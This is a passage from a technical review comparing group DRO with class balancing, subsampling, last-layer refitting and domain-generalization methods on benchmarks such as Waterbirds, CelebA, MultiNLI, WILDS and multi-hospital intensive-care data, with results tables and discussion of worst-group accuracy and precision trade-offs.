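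Time per epoch overstates how much computation subsampling saves on a small dataset. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 images, and its best run needed about 175 epochs, or 39,000 image presentations. Group DRO's best run stopped after six epochs on the full training set, or 29,000 presentations. On CelebA, subsampling needed far fewer presentations than group DRO, about 45,000 against 2.5 million.

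### Balancing classes without group labels

Balancing the classes needs no group labels for training, but the balancing method matters. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping, until the networks nearly fitted the training data. When they drew the smaller class more often or gave it more weight in the loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments first rose, then collapsed, and by the end of training was no better than without balancing.

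They think the network overfits the rare group inside the small class. On CelebA, balancing the classes makes each photograph of a blond man count almost six times as much, and a long training run repeats the same 1,387 photographs many times. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which may be why class reweighting did well in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

Discarding data from the larger class avoids this problem but can lower worst-group accuracy by removing examples of a rare group. In Waterbirds, the larger class includes a rare group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the only rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Checking which class contains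 the rare groups is enough to predict which case applies.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise that discards part of the larger class and then samples both classes equally often from the rest. It beat all three simple methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but plain subsampling was better on CelebA. They found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable form of class balancing.

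### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues had found that an ordinary network recognises the birds in Waterbirds well but lets the background override them. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the network's features and replaces the final linear layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Remove the last layer and run each validation image through the rest. For a ResNet50 this turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features.
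3. Build a balanced set by taking all the validation examples of the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the others. This gives 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA.
4. Fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels, with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty is useful because there are more features than images. Its strength is the only setting to tune, and half of the validation data serves for tuning it before the final fit.
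5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

Once the features are computed, this takes minutes on one GPU, even with 1.2 million images. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with the published figures for group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Last layer refitted, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Last layer refitted, average | Group DRO, average |
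|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

The Waterbirds comparison somewhat favours the refit, because the validation set it learned from has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, and group DRO used them only for selection. CelebA is a fairer test, because the refit had 182 images of blond men to learn from and group DRO had 1,387. The two methods still finished within a point of each other on CelebA.

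#### Why refitting works

Later work traced the gain from refitting the last layer to the balance of the held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues had reported in 2023 that refitting helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the geometry of the features explained this and found no support for the idea. They then varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately in the training data and the held-out data.

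Refitting brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the held-out set was worse balanced. The refitted model also scored about the same as a network trained by ERM on data with the same balance. Refitting is therefore best understood as a way of balancing the data that needs group labels for a few hundred examples instead of the whole training set. Hill and colleagues conclude that methods that refit the last layer without group labels are unlikely to beat refitting with group labels.

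Making the groups equal in size is not always best. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues connect this with a finding by Qiao and colleagues (2025) that the best mixture on that dataset gives extra weight to the large groups. Exact balance also seems unnecessary on the image datasets. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced held-out set with an uneven one of the same size, and deep feature reweighting kept its worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This is useful when examples of the rare group are expensive to collect.

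#### When the features are missing

A new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half, which was the misleading cue, and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck and the digit always matched the label in training, the features contained too little information about the photograph for refitting the last layer to recover it well. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy.

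Their experiment with texture was partly successful. When the shape and the texture of an object conflict, a standard ResNet50 relies on shape in 21% of its decisions. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes in the last few layers. They refitted a classifier on selected features from all the layers and report that this significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

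### What strong decay does to the features

Refitting the last layer can also test whether group DRO teaches a network better features. If it does, a network trained with group DRO should still have higher worst-group accuracy than an ERM network after both get a new last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the refit.

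| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% → 91.1% | 44.0% → 89.4% | 67.5% → 72.6% | 61.0% → 78.8% |
| Group DRO, last epoch | 68.5% → 88.2% | 66.3% → 90.4% | 70.1% → 71.8% | 70.6% → 80.2% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% → 89.9% | 90.6% → 91.1% | 73.5% → 73.3% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

The CivilComments figures are higher than in the previous table because this study merged the eight identity attributes into one, which gives four groups instead of 16.

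After the refit, the three kinds of training were within about three points of each other on every dataset. Early stopping improved group DRO by 22 points on Waterbirds before the refit, but by less than two afterwards. So group DRO and early stopping help mostly by better weighting features that ERM also learns. The best group DRO models gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their original last layers were already close to optimal.

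Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern for weight decay. With ERM on CelebA, training without weight decay gave the worst result before the refit, about five points below the best setting, but the best result after it. Some decay helped the features only on a dataset of satellite images. They conclude that strong regularisation is not necessary for learning good features.

Their ERM runs on images stopped at λ = 0.01, a hundredth of the "strong" value for Waterbirds, so they don't directly show what λ = 1 does to the features. Two other results partly fill the gap. The search for group DRO did include λ = 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and the winning models had no better features than ERM on the first and only slightly better ones on the second. For BERT on MultiNLI, they raised decay much further:

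| λ | ERM, worst group | After refitting | Recovering negation from the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |

The last column gives the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts whether the sentence contains a negation word. At λ = 3, the features contained less information about the task and more about the misleading cue than they did without decay.

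This weakens the case for strong decay but doesn't contradict the 2019 result. Group DRO still needs strong decay or early stopping if the network will be used as trained. But if the benefit is mostly in the last layer, refitting that layer can supply it in minutes, without a search over λ for the whole network. A refit is also a useful check on a group DRO model. If it raises worst-group accuracy by many points, the model was probably trained with too little decay or for too many epochs.

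#### The effect of pretraining

The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice of training method. A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new last layer and no other training on the birds. ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94% with the same procedure. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning because the larger ImageNet's classes include many of the same bird types.

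On MultiNLI, replacing BERT with DeBERTa-Base, a later language model, raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 80.4%, which is higher than group DRO achieved with BERT in any of these studies. DeBERTa-Large with a new last layer reached 84.8%. Anyone still using an old pretrained model should probably replace it before trying a different training objective.

### Results by type of shift

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, called SubpopBench, with 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method and repeated the best with three seeds, training more than 10,000 models in all. Their search varied the learning rate and batch size but not weight decay, so it tests group DRO without the strong penalty. These are the results with group labels for all the data:

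| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Reweighting groups | 86.9% | 89.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Resampling groups | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |

They selected the models for this table by accuracy on the test set, to find the best each method could do, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained at standard settings, and far below the 91.4% they reached after tuning weight decay. It is therefore weak evidence against group DRO with strong weight decay. Refitting the last layer reached 91.0% without strong weight decay.

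Yang and colleagues also split the network into features and classifier and balanced the data when training one or the other. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ERM.

| Main type of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
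| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute values absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows support the view that ERM's features are good enough and only the classifier needs correcting. The third row, which includes MultiNLI, does not, because a balanced classifier gave no gain there and balanced training of the features gave an average gain of 1.1 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough for only some shifts. The 1.1-point gain is weak evidence that they fall short on others, but the lack of any gain from the classifier is informative.

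#### Selection without group labels

Having no group labels in the validation set can reduce worst-group accuracy much less than Idrissi and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues stopped training at the epoch with the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary class labels. On average over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points lower than at the best possible stopping point, compared with 10.2 points lower when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy.

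This works when the rare group accounts for a noticeable share of its class's errors. It is less reliable when the group is a small part of the class. In CelebA's validation set, men are only 6% of the blond people, so accuracy on the blond class mostly reflects the women. This method lost 5.0 points there, still less than the 18.6 lost when selecting by overall accuracy.

### Patient data

Four of the datasets in SubpopBench come from hospitals. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are collections of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect whether any disease is present. MIMICNotes asks for a prediction of death from the first 48 hours of clinical notes. In CXRMultisite the task is to detect pneumonia, and Yang and colleagues built in a misleading cue by taking 90% of the patients with pneumonia from one source and 90% of the healthy ones from another. They give these worst-group accuracies for training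 and selection without group labels, where group DRO treats each class as a group:

| Dataset | ERM | Resampling classes | Group DRO on classes | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% |

The large gain on CheXpert comes from correcting for a rare class, since only about a tenth of the patients are in the smaller class and simple resampling did almost as well as group DRO. On MIMIC-CXR, where the classes are roughly 60% and 40% of patients, all three methods did slightly worse than ERM. Based on these results, a hospital has good reason to balance its classes but little reason to prefer group DRO for doing so.

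These results do not show what group DRO would achieve with labels for the patients' groups. In a separate experiment with a ResNet50 on CheXpert, such labels did not improve last-layer refitting, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.2% with them and 75.4% without. Better pretraining helped less on CheXpert than on the bird photographs of Waterbirds. When the pretraining data grew from ImageNet to 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, the worst-group accuracy of ERM with a vision transformer rose from 51.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 40.4% to 48.7% on CheXpert.

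Group DRO can't be used when the training data has no group labels. Izmailov and colleagues had this problem with X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already had a chest drain, so a model could detect the drain instead of the disease, but only the validation and test images had labels for the drain. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model scores a sick patient above a healthy one, for whichever group of sick patients (with or without a drain) was harder. It was 68.8% for ERM, 71.6% after refitting the last layer, and 71.3% with reweighted classes and no refit.

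### What the other groups lose

In the 2019 experiments, tuned group DRO's average accuracy was 3.8 points below that of ordinary ERM on Waterbirds and 1.9 points below it on CelebA. A drop of a few points can mean many more errors. On 1,000 images with the training proportions of Waterbirds, ERM would get about 27 wrong, including five of the 12 waterbirds on land. Group DRO would get 65 wrong, including one of those 12. That is about four fewer mistakes on the rare group and about 42 more on the others.

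Group DRO has higher average accuracy than ERM if the groups that are rare in training are common in use. On the Waterbirds test set, where backgrounds are balanced, average accuracy in SubpopBench was 84.1% for ERM and 88.8% for group DRO. The choice of method therefore depends on how common each group will be and how much errors on it matter.

Accuracy also leaves out what happens to the people who receive a particular label. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and calibration error measures how far its stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. These figures are from the same benchmark, with group labels available:

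| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision of any class | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| | Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 8.0% | 98.1% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7% | 57.8% | 8.1% | 90.0% |
| | Group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% | 12.2% | 88.8% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.8% | 76.0% | 8.1% | 93.6% |
| | Group DRO | 76.0% | 74.7% | 9.8% | 93.7% |
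| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 91.0% |
| | Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 9.1% | 95.5% |

On CivilComments, half of the comments that the group DRO model labelled as toxic were not toxic. Yang and colleagues call the conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental, and consider it alarming for medical diagnosis. The conflict isn't universal, though, since both measures improved in the Waterbirds rows, along with calibration.

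On CelebA the area under the curve hardly changed, so group DRO ranked the photographs by blondness about as well as ERM did. Most of the drop in precision must therefore come from group DRO predicting "blond" more often. The cheaper methods also lower precision. Refitting the last layer gave a precision of 63.2% and a calibration error of 8.9%. A moderator or a doctor who needs high precision should include precision in the selection rule, whichever method they use.

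A method can also improve its objective without improving the predictions. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tested forms of robust training on a task where the model assigns codes and more detailed sub-codes. Compared with plain fine-tuning, standard DRO lowered the average loss over the groups but reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A modified weighting rule raised both scores by 1.1 points.

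Mistaken labels are another risk, for fixed group weights as much as for group DRO. With equal weight on each group, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, so a single wrong label in the rare group can do disproportionate harm. Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse on MultiNLI when they weighted the groups equally in the loss, and they attribute this to noise in the rare groups.

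### Where group DRO still leads

Group DRO's lead over cheaper methods is clearest on MultiNLI. With BERT, it beat the best balancing method by 8.4 points in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison and last-layer refitting by 3.0 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. It beat resampling by 3.7 points in SubpopBench, but Izmailov and colleagues found a lead of only 0.9 points over a refitted ERM network. None of these studies tested whether the lead holds with a stronger model such as DeBERTa.

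Group DRO may also be the better choice when there are very few held-out examples of the rare group. The smallest group limits the size of a balanced set for refitting, so with two validation images per rare group, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments, the set would contain eight images.

Group DRO has no consistent lead on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments once the alternatives get the same tuning. For data like these, it makes sense to try refitting the last layer of a well-pretrained ERM network first, and subsampling the groups second. Group DRO with a full search over weight decay is worth the extra compute if both methods leave worst-group accuracy well below what the application needs.

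## Testing on groups absent from training

Group DRO's guarantee covers every mixture of the training groups but no other distribution. A model trained on data from hospitals A and B can therefore do well at both and still fail at hospital C, where the patients and scanners are different.

### What weighted averages miss

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proved an earlier version of Słowik and Bottou's result in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Under standard regularity conditions, a model with the lowest worst-group loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses, even if we subtract a constant from each group's loss to allow for harder groups. They concluded that if every weighted average of the training sets favours a spurious feature, a group DRO model will also use that feature on new data.

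Their example is a regression with two inputs, where X₁ is a cause of the target Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one training set and 20 in the other. For a given σ², the best prediction of Y is

(X₁ + σ²X₂)/(1 + σ²).

A mixture of the two training sets has the same solution as a single set with an intermediate σ², so the coefficient of X₂ is always between 0.91 and 0.95. No linear model has a lower loss on the set with σ² = 20 than on the other, so group DRO minimises the loss on that set, which gives a coefficient of 0.95. The group DRO model's mean squared error on that set is about 0.95, compared with 20 for a model that uses only X₁. If a new laboratory measures X₂ less precisely, with a noise variance of 100, and σ² is still 20, the group DRO model's error rises to about 91, while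 the error of the model that uses only X₁ stays at 20.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an image dataset that has become a standard test. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, then switched the label of a random quarter of the images. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green according to its label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set. The table gives the error of a classifier that uses only shape or only colour.

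| Feature used | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If each training set is a group, the worst-group error is 20% when classifying by colour and 25% when classifying by shape, so group DRO favours the colour classifier, which is wrong on 90% of the test images. Combining the features does not help, because when the features disagree, colour is more likely to be right in both training sets, so the best classifier follows colour. Strong weight decay can't fix this either, because even a model that minimises the worst-group loss perfectly fails on the test images.

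Group DRO favours shape if the groups are instead formed by label and colour. In two of the resulting four groups, colour and label always disagree. A classifier that uses colour is wrong on every image in those two groups, while one that uses shape is wrong on 25% of the images in every group.

The guarantee now covers the test set as well, because the test set is a mixture of the same four groups, whereas it was not a mixture of the original ones. The two groups where colour misleads make up 90% of the test set but 15% of the training images, if the training sets are equal in size. However, someone has to suspect colour and label it before the new groups can be formed. The original groups fail because they mix opposite cases, like the imperfect groups that Zhou and colleagues tested.

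Experiments with neural networks agree with this calculation. Krueger and colleagues (2020) used the two training sets as groups in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for group DRO, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey versions of the images.

### Benchmarks with new domains

In *WILDS* and similar benchmarks, a domain is a source or type of data, such as a hospital, a camera site or a style of picture. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, using a benchmark called DomainBed. The researchers trained on all but one domain of each dataset, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain. Group DRO used the training domains as its groups. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for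 each method and test domain, and ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

They also compared three ways of selecting the settings:

- **Training domains:** use validation images from the domains in the training set.
- **Leave one domain out:** leave out each training domain in turn, test on it, and choose the settings with the best average. Then retrain on all the training domains.
- **Test domain:** use validation images from the test domain. This is not possible in a real application, so it serves only as a reference.

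The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets, and accuracy on two of them, Terra Incognita and the coloured digits. Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from different camera sites. The coloured digits have three colour settings, and each is used in turn as the test domain.

| Selection | All, ERM | All, group DRO | Camera sites, ERM | Camera sites, group DRO | Coloured digits, ERM | Coloured digits, group DRO |
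|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 42.5% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 61.2% |

Group DRO had a lower average than ERM under all three model-selection methods, and none of the other training methods beat ERM's average by more than a point. With selection on the training domains, most of the gap between group DRO and ERM came from DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. Without DomainNet, their averages differ by 0.4 points. So on most of these datasets, group DRO was no better than ERM and not much worse.

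Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit ERM's good results to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They also question the benchmark, because there is little reason to expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and anyone who needed such a network could label a few cartoons.

WILDS has more realistic changes and usually many more domains. Koh and colleagues chose the settings on validation data from domains that were in neither the training set nor the test set. These are the results for seven of the ten datasets:

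| Dataset | New in the test data | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera sites | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| GlobalWheat | Sources of field images | Accuracy, averaged over domains | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| FMoW | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| PovertyMap | Countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.39 |
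| Amazon | Reviewers | Accuracy, 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| CivilComments | Nothing | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 70.0% |

Group DRO did better than ERM only on CivilComments, where every test group was in the training data. On the other nine datasets, including three not shown, it did worse. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, the gap was 1.9 points, while the standard deviation was 6.4 points for ERM and 7.3 for group DRO. The loss of seven points at new camera sites is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

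Moving to new domains reduced performance far more than the choice of method affected it. ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 was 93.2% at the training hospitals, about 23 points higher than at the new one. On iWildCam, its score was 47.0 at the training sites and 31.0 at new ones. Koh and colleagues suggest that group DRO works on CivilComments because the worst group is a minority that needs more weight. But a hospital with a high training loss may just have blurrier images, and giving those images more weight does not prepare a model for a different hospital.

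#### Intensive care

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, examined the same question using records of 334,812 intensive-care stays from a Dutch database, a Swiss one and two American ones, eICU and MIMIC IV. They trained models on three of the databases to predict death, acute kidney injury or sepsis, then tested them on the fourth. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

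| Source left out | Death, ERM | Death, group DRO | Kidney injury, ERM | Kidney injury, group DRO | Sepsis, ERM | Sepsis, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.728 |
| Swiss | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.734 |
| eICU | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| MIMIC IV | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.785 |

Group DRO was significantly better than ERM in two of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, the best record of the five special methods tested. But the threshold was p < 0.1, so chance alone would probably produce about one significant difference in 12 comparisons. The average gain was 0.001.

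Training on several sources helped more. Models trained on one source and tested on another lost up to 0.21, with the largest drop for kidney injury when the model was trained on Dutch data and tested on eICU. Models trained on three sources often did about as well on the fourth as the best single-source model. But these three-source models also tended to overestimate patients' risks at the new source, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the predictions before using them.

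#### What has changed since

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have not overturned these results, but much of the apparent agreement comes from copied figures. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies of 85.5% for ERM and 84.4% for group DRO on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It took both figures from DomainBed, and they also appear in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats DomainBed's ERM result as the field's pivotal finding and uses it to motivate a new benchmark.

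Models pretrained on web data have seen almost every kind of image, so good results on a supposedly unfamiliar style may only mean that the style was in their pretraining data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by dividing a large web collection into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, then training CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on controlled mixtures of the two. When CLIP was trained on only one kind, its performance on the other fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.

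Other recent work gives the model information about the new domain at prediction time. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) shows that when the same input should get different predictions in different domains, adding a description of the domain to the input can beat ERM on the pooled data. A new hospital could supply such a description, for example its country and the make of its scanners, without labelling any patients.

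### Attempts to go beyond mixtures

#### Extrapolating the training losses

Krueger and colleagues' method, risk extrapolation, changes one condition in the group DRO objective. The weights on the groups must still add up to 1, but each may be as low as a negative number c. With m groups, the highest weighted loss is

(1 − mc) × (the largest group loss) + c × (the sum of the group losses).

With c = 0 this is group DRO. In the coloured-digit example, c = −1 gives 3 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.30 for colour and 3 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0.25 for shape, so shape becomes the better choice. The same holds for any c below −0.5.

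Giving one training set a negative weight extrapolates the difference between the two. Weights of 2 and −1 describe a set where the colour is wrong in 30% of the images, since 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%. The test set corresponds to weights of 8 and −7. Extrapolation works here because the test set differs from the training sets in the same way they differ from each other, in how often the colour is wrong. If hospitals A and B use the same scanner, extrapolating from their losses cannot prepare a model for a different scanner at hospital C.

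In practice, Krueger and colleagues prefer a simpler version, V-REx, which minimises the sum of the group losses plus a penalty on their variance. On the coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, compared with 66.9% for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM, developed by Arjovsky and colleagues, aims to learn features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training set. Both results used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had published for this dataset, and the paper notes that some of its figures came from tuning on the test set.

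These gains disappear when settings are chosen without test data. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, IRM scored 70.2% when settings were chosen on the test domain but 51.8% when they were chosen on the training domains. V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains. A model that uses shape is less accurate on the training domains than one that uses colour, so choosing by accuracy on those domains tends to reject the shape-based model.

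V-REx also has trouble when some domains are noisier than others, because it can then equalise the losses only by making the model worse on the easy domains. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that V-REx raised the area under the curve for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss data, the largest gain in their study, but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 on the other three sources. Someone without labels from the new hospital could not have known whether V-REx would improve or worsen the result.

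#### Regrouping the training data

The coloured digits show that different groups can bring a new domain within the guarantee. Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization*, tried to find better groups automatically. Their Group-DRO++ ignores the domain labels and works in a loop:

1. Run every training image through the network and divide the resulting features into clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
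2. Train with group DRO for a set number of steps, using the clusters as groups. An extra term in the loss reduces the harm from images in the wrong cluster.
3. Compute the features again with the updated network, form new clusters and repeat.

They report that this method and a related one, which trains several models together, beat ERM by 1.5% to 9% on four benchmarks, including PACS and Camelyon17. These gains are much larger than other work has found for group DRO with the given domains. But the clustering step does not identify which differences between images are spurious. It could group digits by shape as easily as by colour, and when Zhou and colleagues clustered tweets by text similarity, group DRO did no better than ERM.

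Medical knowledge can also guide the grouping. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) predicted hospital readmission across institutions in eICU. The basic model's area under the curve was 0.513, barely better than guessing. Using the discovered domains raised it to 0.621, which closed about 60% of the gap between the basic model and an "oracle" reference model (0.693). The comparison did not include group DRO.

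#### Limiting what the worst case can be

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (Setlur et al., 2023) uses no group labels in training. It assumes that a simple feature, such as the background, separates the rare group from other examples with the same label. The method trains two networks in turn, a classifier and an adversary. For each example, the adversary receives the classifier's last-layer features and the correct label, and assigns a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to give high weights to examples with a high loss.

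A penalty restricts the adversary to simple rules by limiting either the information that passes through its hidden layer or the size of its weights. The adversary can still easily separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, but it can't single out scattered mislabelled images, because no simple rule describes them. This avoids the excessive pessimism that Hu and colleagues found when an adversary can upweight any example.

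The method worked fairly well on known groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.4%, compared with 71.0% for ERM, 75.5% for DRO with an unrestricted adversary and 91.1% for group DRO with its group labels. On new domains it only matched ERM:

| Method | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.4% | 70.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 31.8% | 66.3% |
| DRO with an unrestricted adversary | 31.0% | 66.8% |
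| Group DRO | 30.4% | 68.5% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO (limited weights) | 32.3% | 71.2% |

The 0.6-point lead over ERM on Camelyon17 is smaller than the standard error of either result. Setlur and colleagues say they used the techniques that keep reweighting effective in large networks, which suggests that a lack of regularisation does not explain group DRO's poor results at the new hospital. They also note that methods like group DRO give no guarantee for new groups. Their own method covers unlabelled groups only if they occur in the training data.

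#### Using causal assumptions

A bound on the error in a new domain needs an assumption about what can change there. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ask the user to state this assumption as a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others and marks those whose mechanisms may differ in the new domain. Their method then finds the highest error a given classifier could have under any causal model that fits both the diagram and the training data. With enough data, and if the diagram is correct, the error in the new domain cannot exceed this value.

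One of their simulations has a label Y with ten causes, an unstable feature W that shares some of Y's random noise, and a feature Z that is an effect of Y. The table gives the error of three classifiers.

| Features used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | One possible new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

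The classifier with the lowest training error fails in the new domain, and its worst-case error is about 90%. Restricting the model to causes of the label Y is not the best remedy, because that would exclude Z, an effect of Y that remains reliable. In the diagram, the way Y produces Z does not change. Whether a feature is safe depends on which mechanisms are stable, and this cannot be determined from the training losses alone.

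The same paper uses the bound to train a classifier. The method finds the new domain where the current classifier does worst, generates data from that domain, and adds it to a collection. It then retrains the classifier to minimise its highest error on any dataset in the collection, and repeats these steps until the bound stops improving. The retraining step has the same objective as group DRO, but the groups are simulated domains that need not be mixtures of the training sets.

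On the coloured digits, the worst-case error was 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than guessing. The new method reached 25%, the best possible value. In one simulated domain, green images had one label, and in the next the colours were reversed, so only shape predicted the label in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues say that the methods were not compared on equal terms, because only theirs received the diagram. For real scans, someone would have to know which properties of an image may change at the new hospital, which is a harder version of the judgement needed to choose groups.

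### When to expect success on a new group

The methods are most likely to work on a new group when it is close to a mixture of the training groups. Suppose the pneumonia scans from hospitals A and B are grouped by diagnosis and by whether a metal token is present. If hospital C puts the tokens on different patients but its scans are otherwise similar, its data is a new mixture of the same groups and the guarantee applies.

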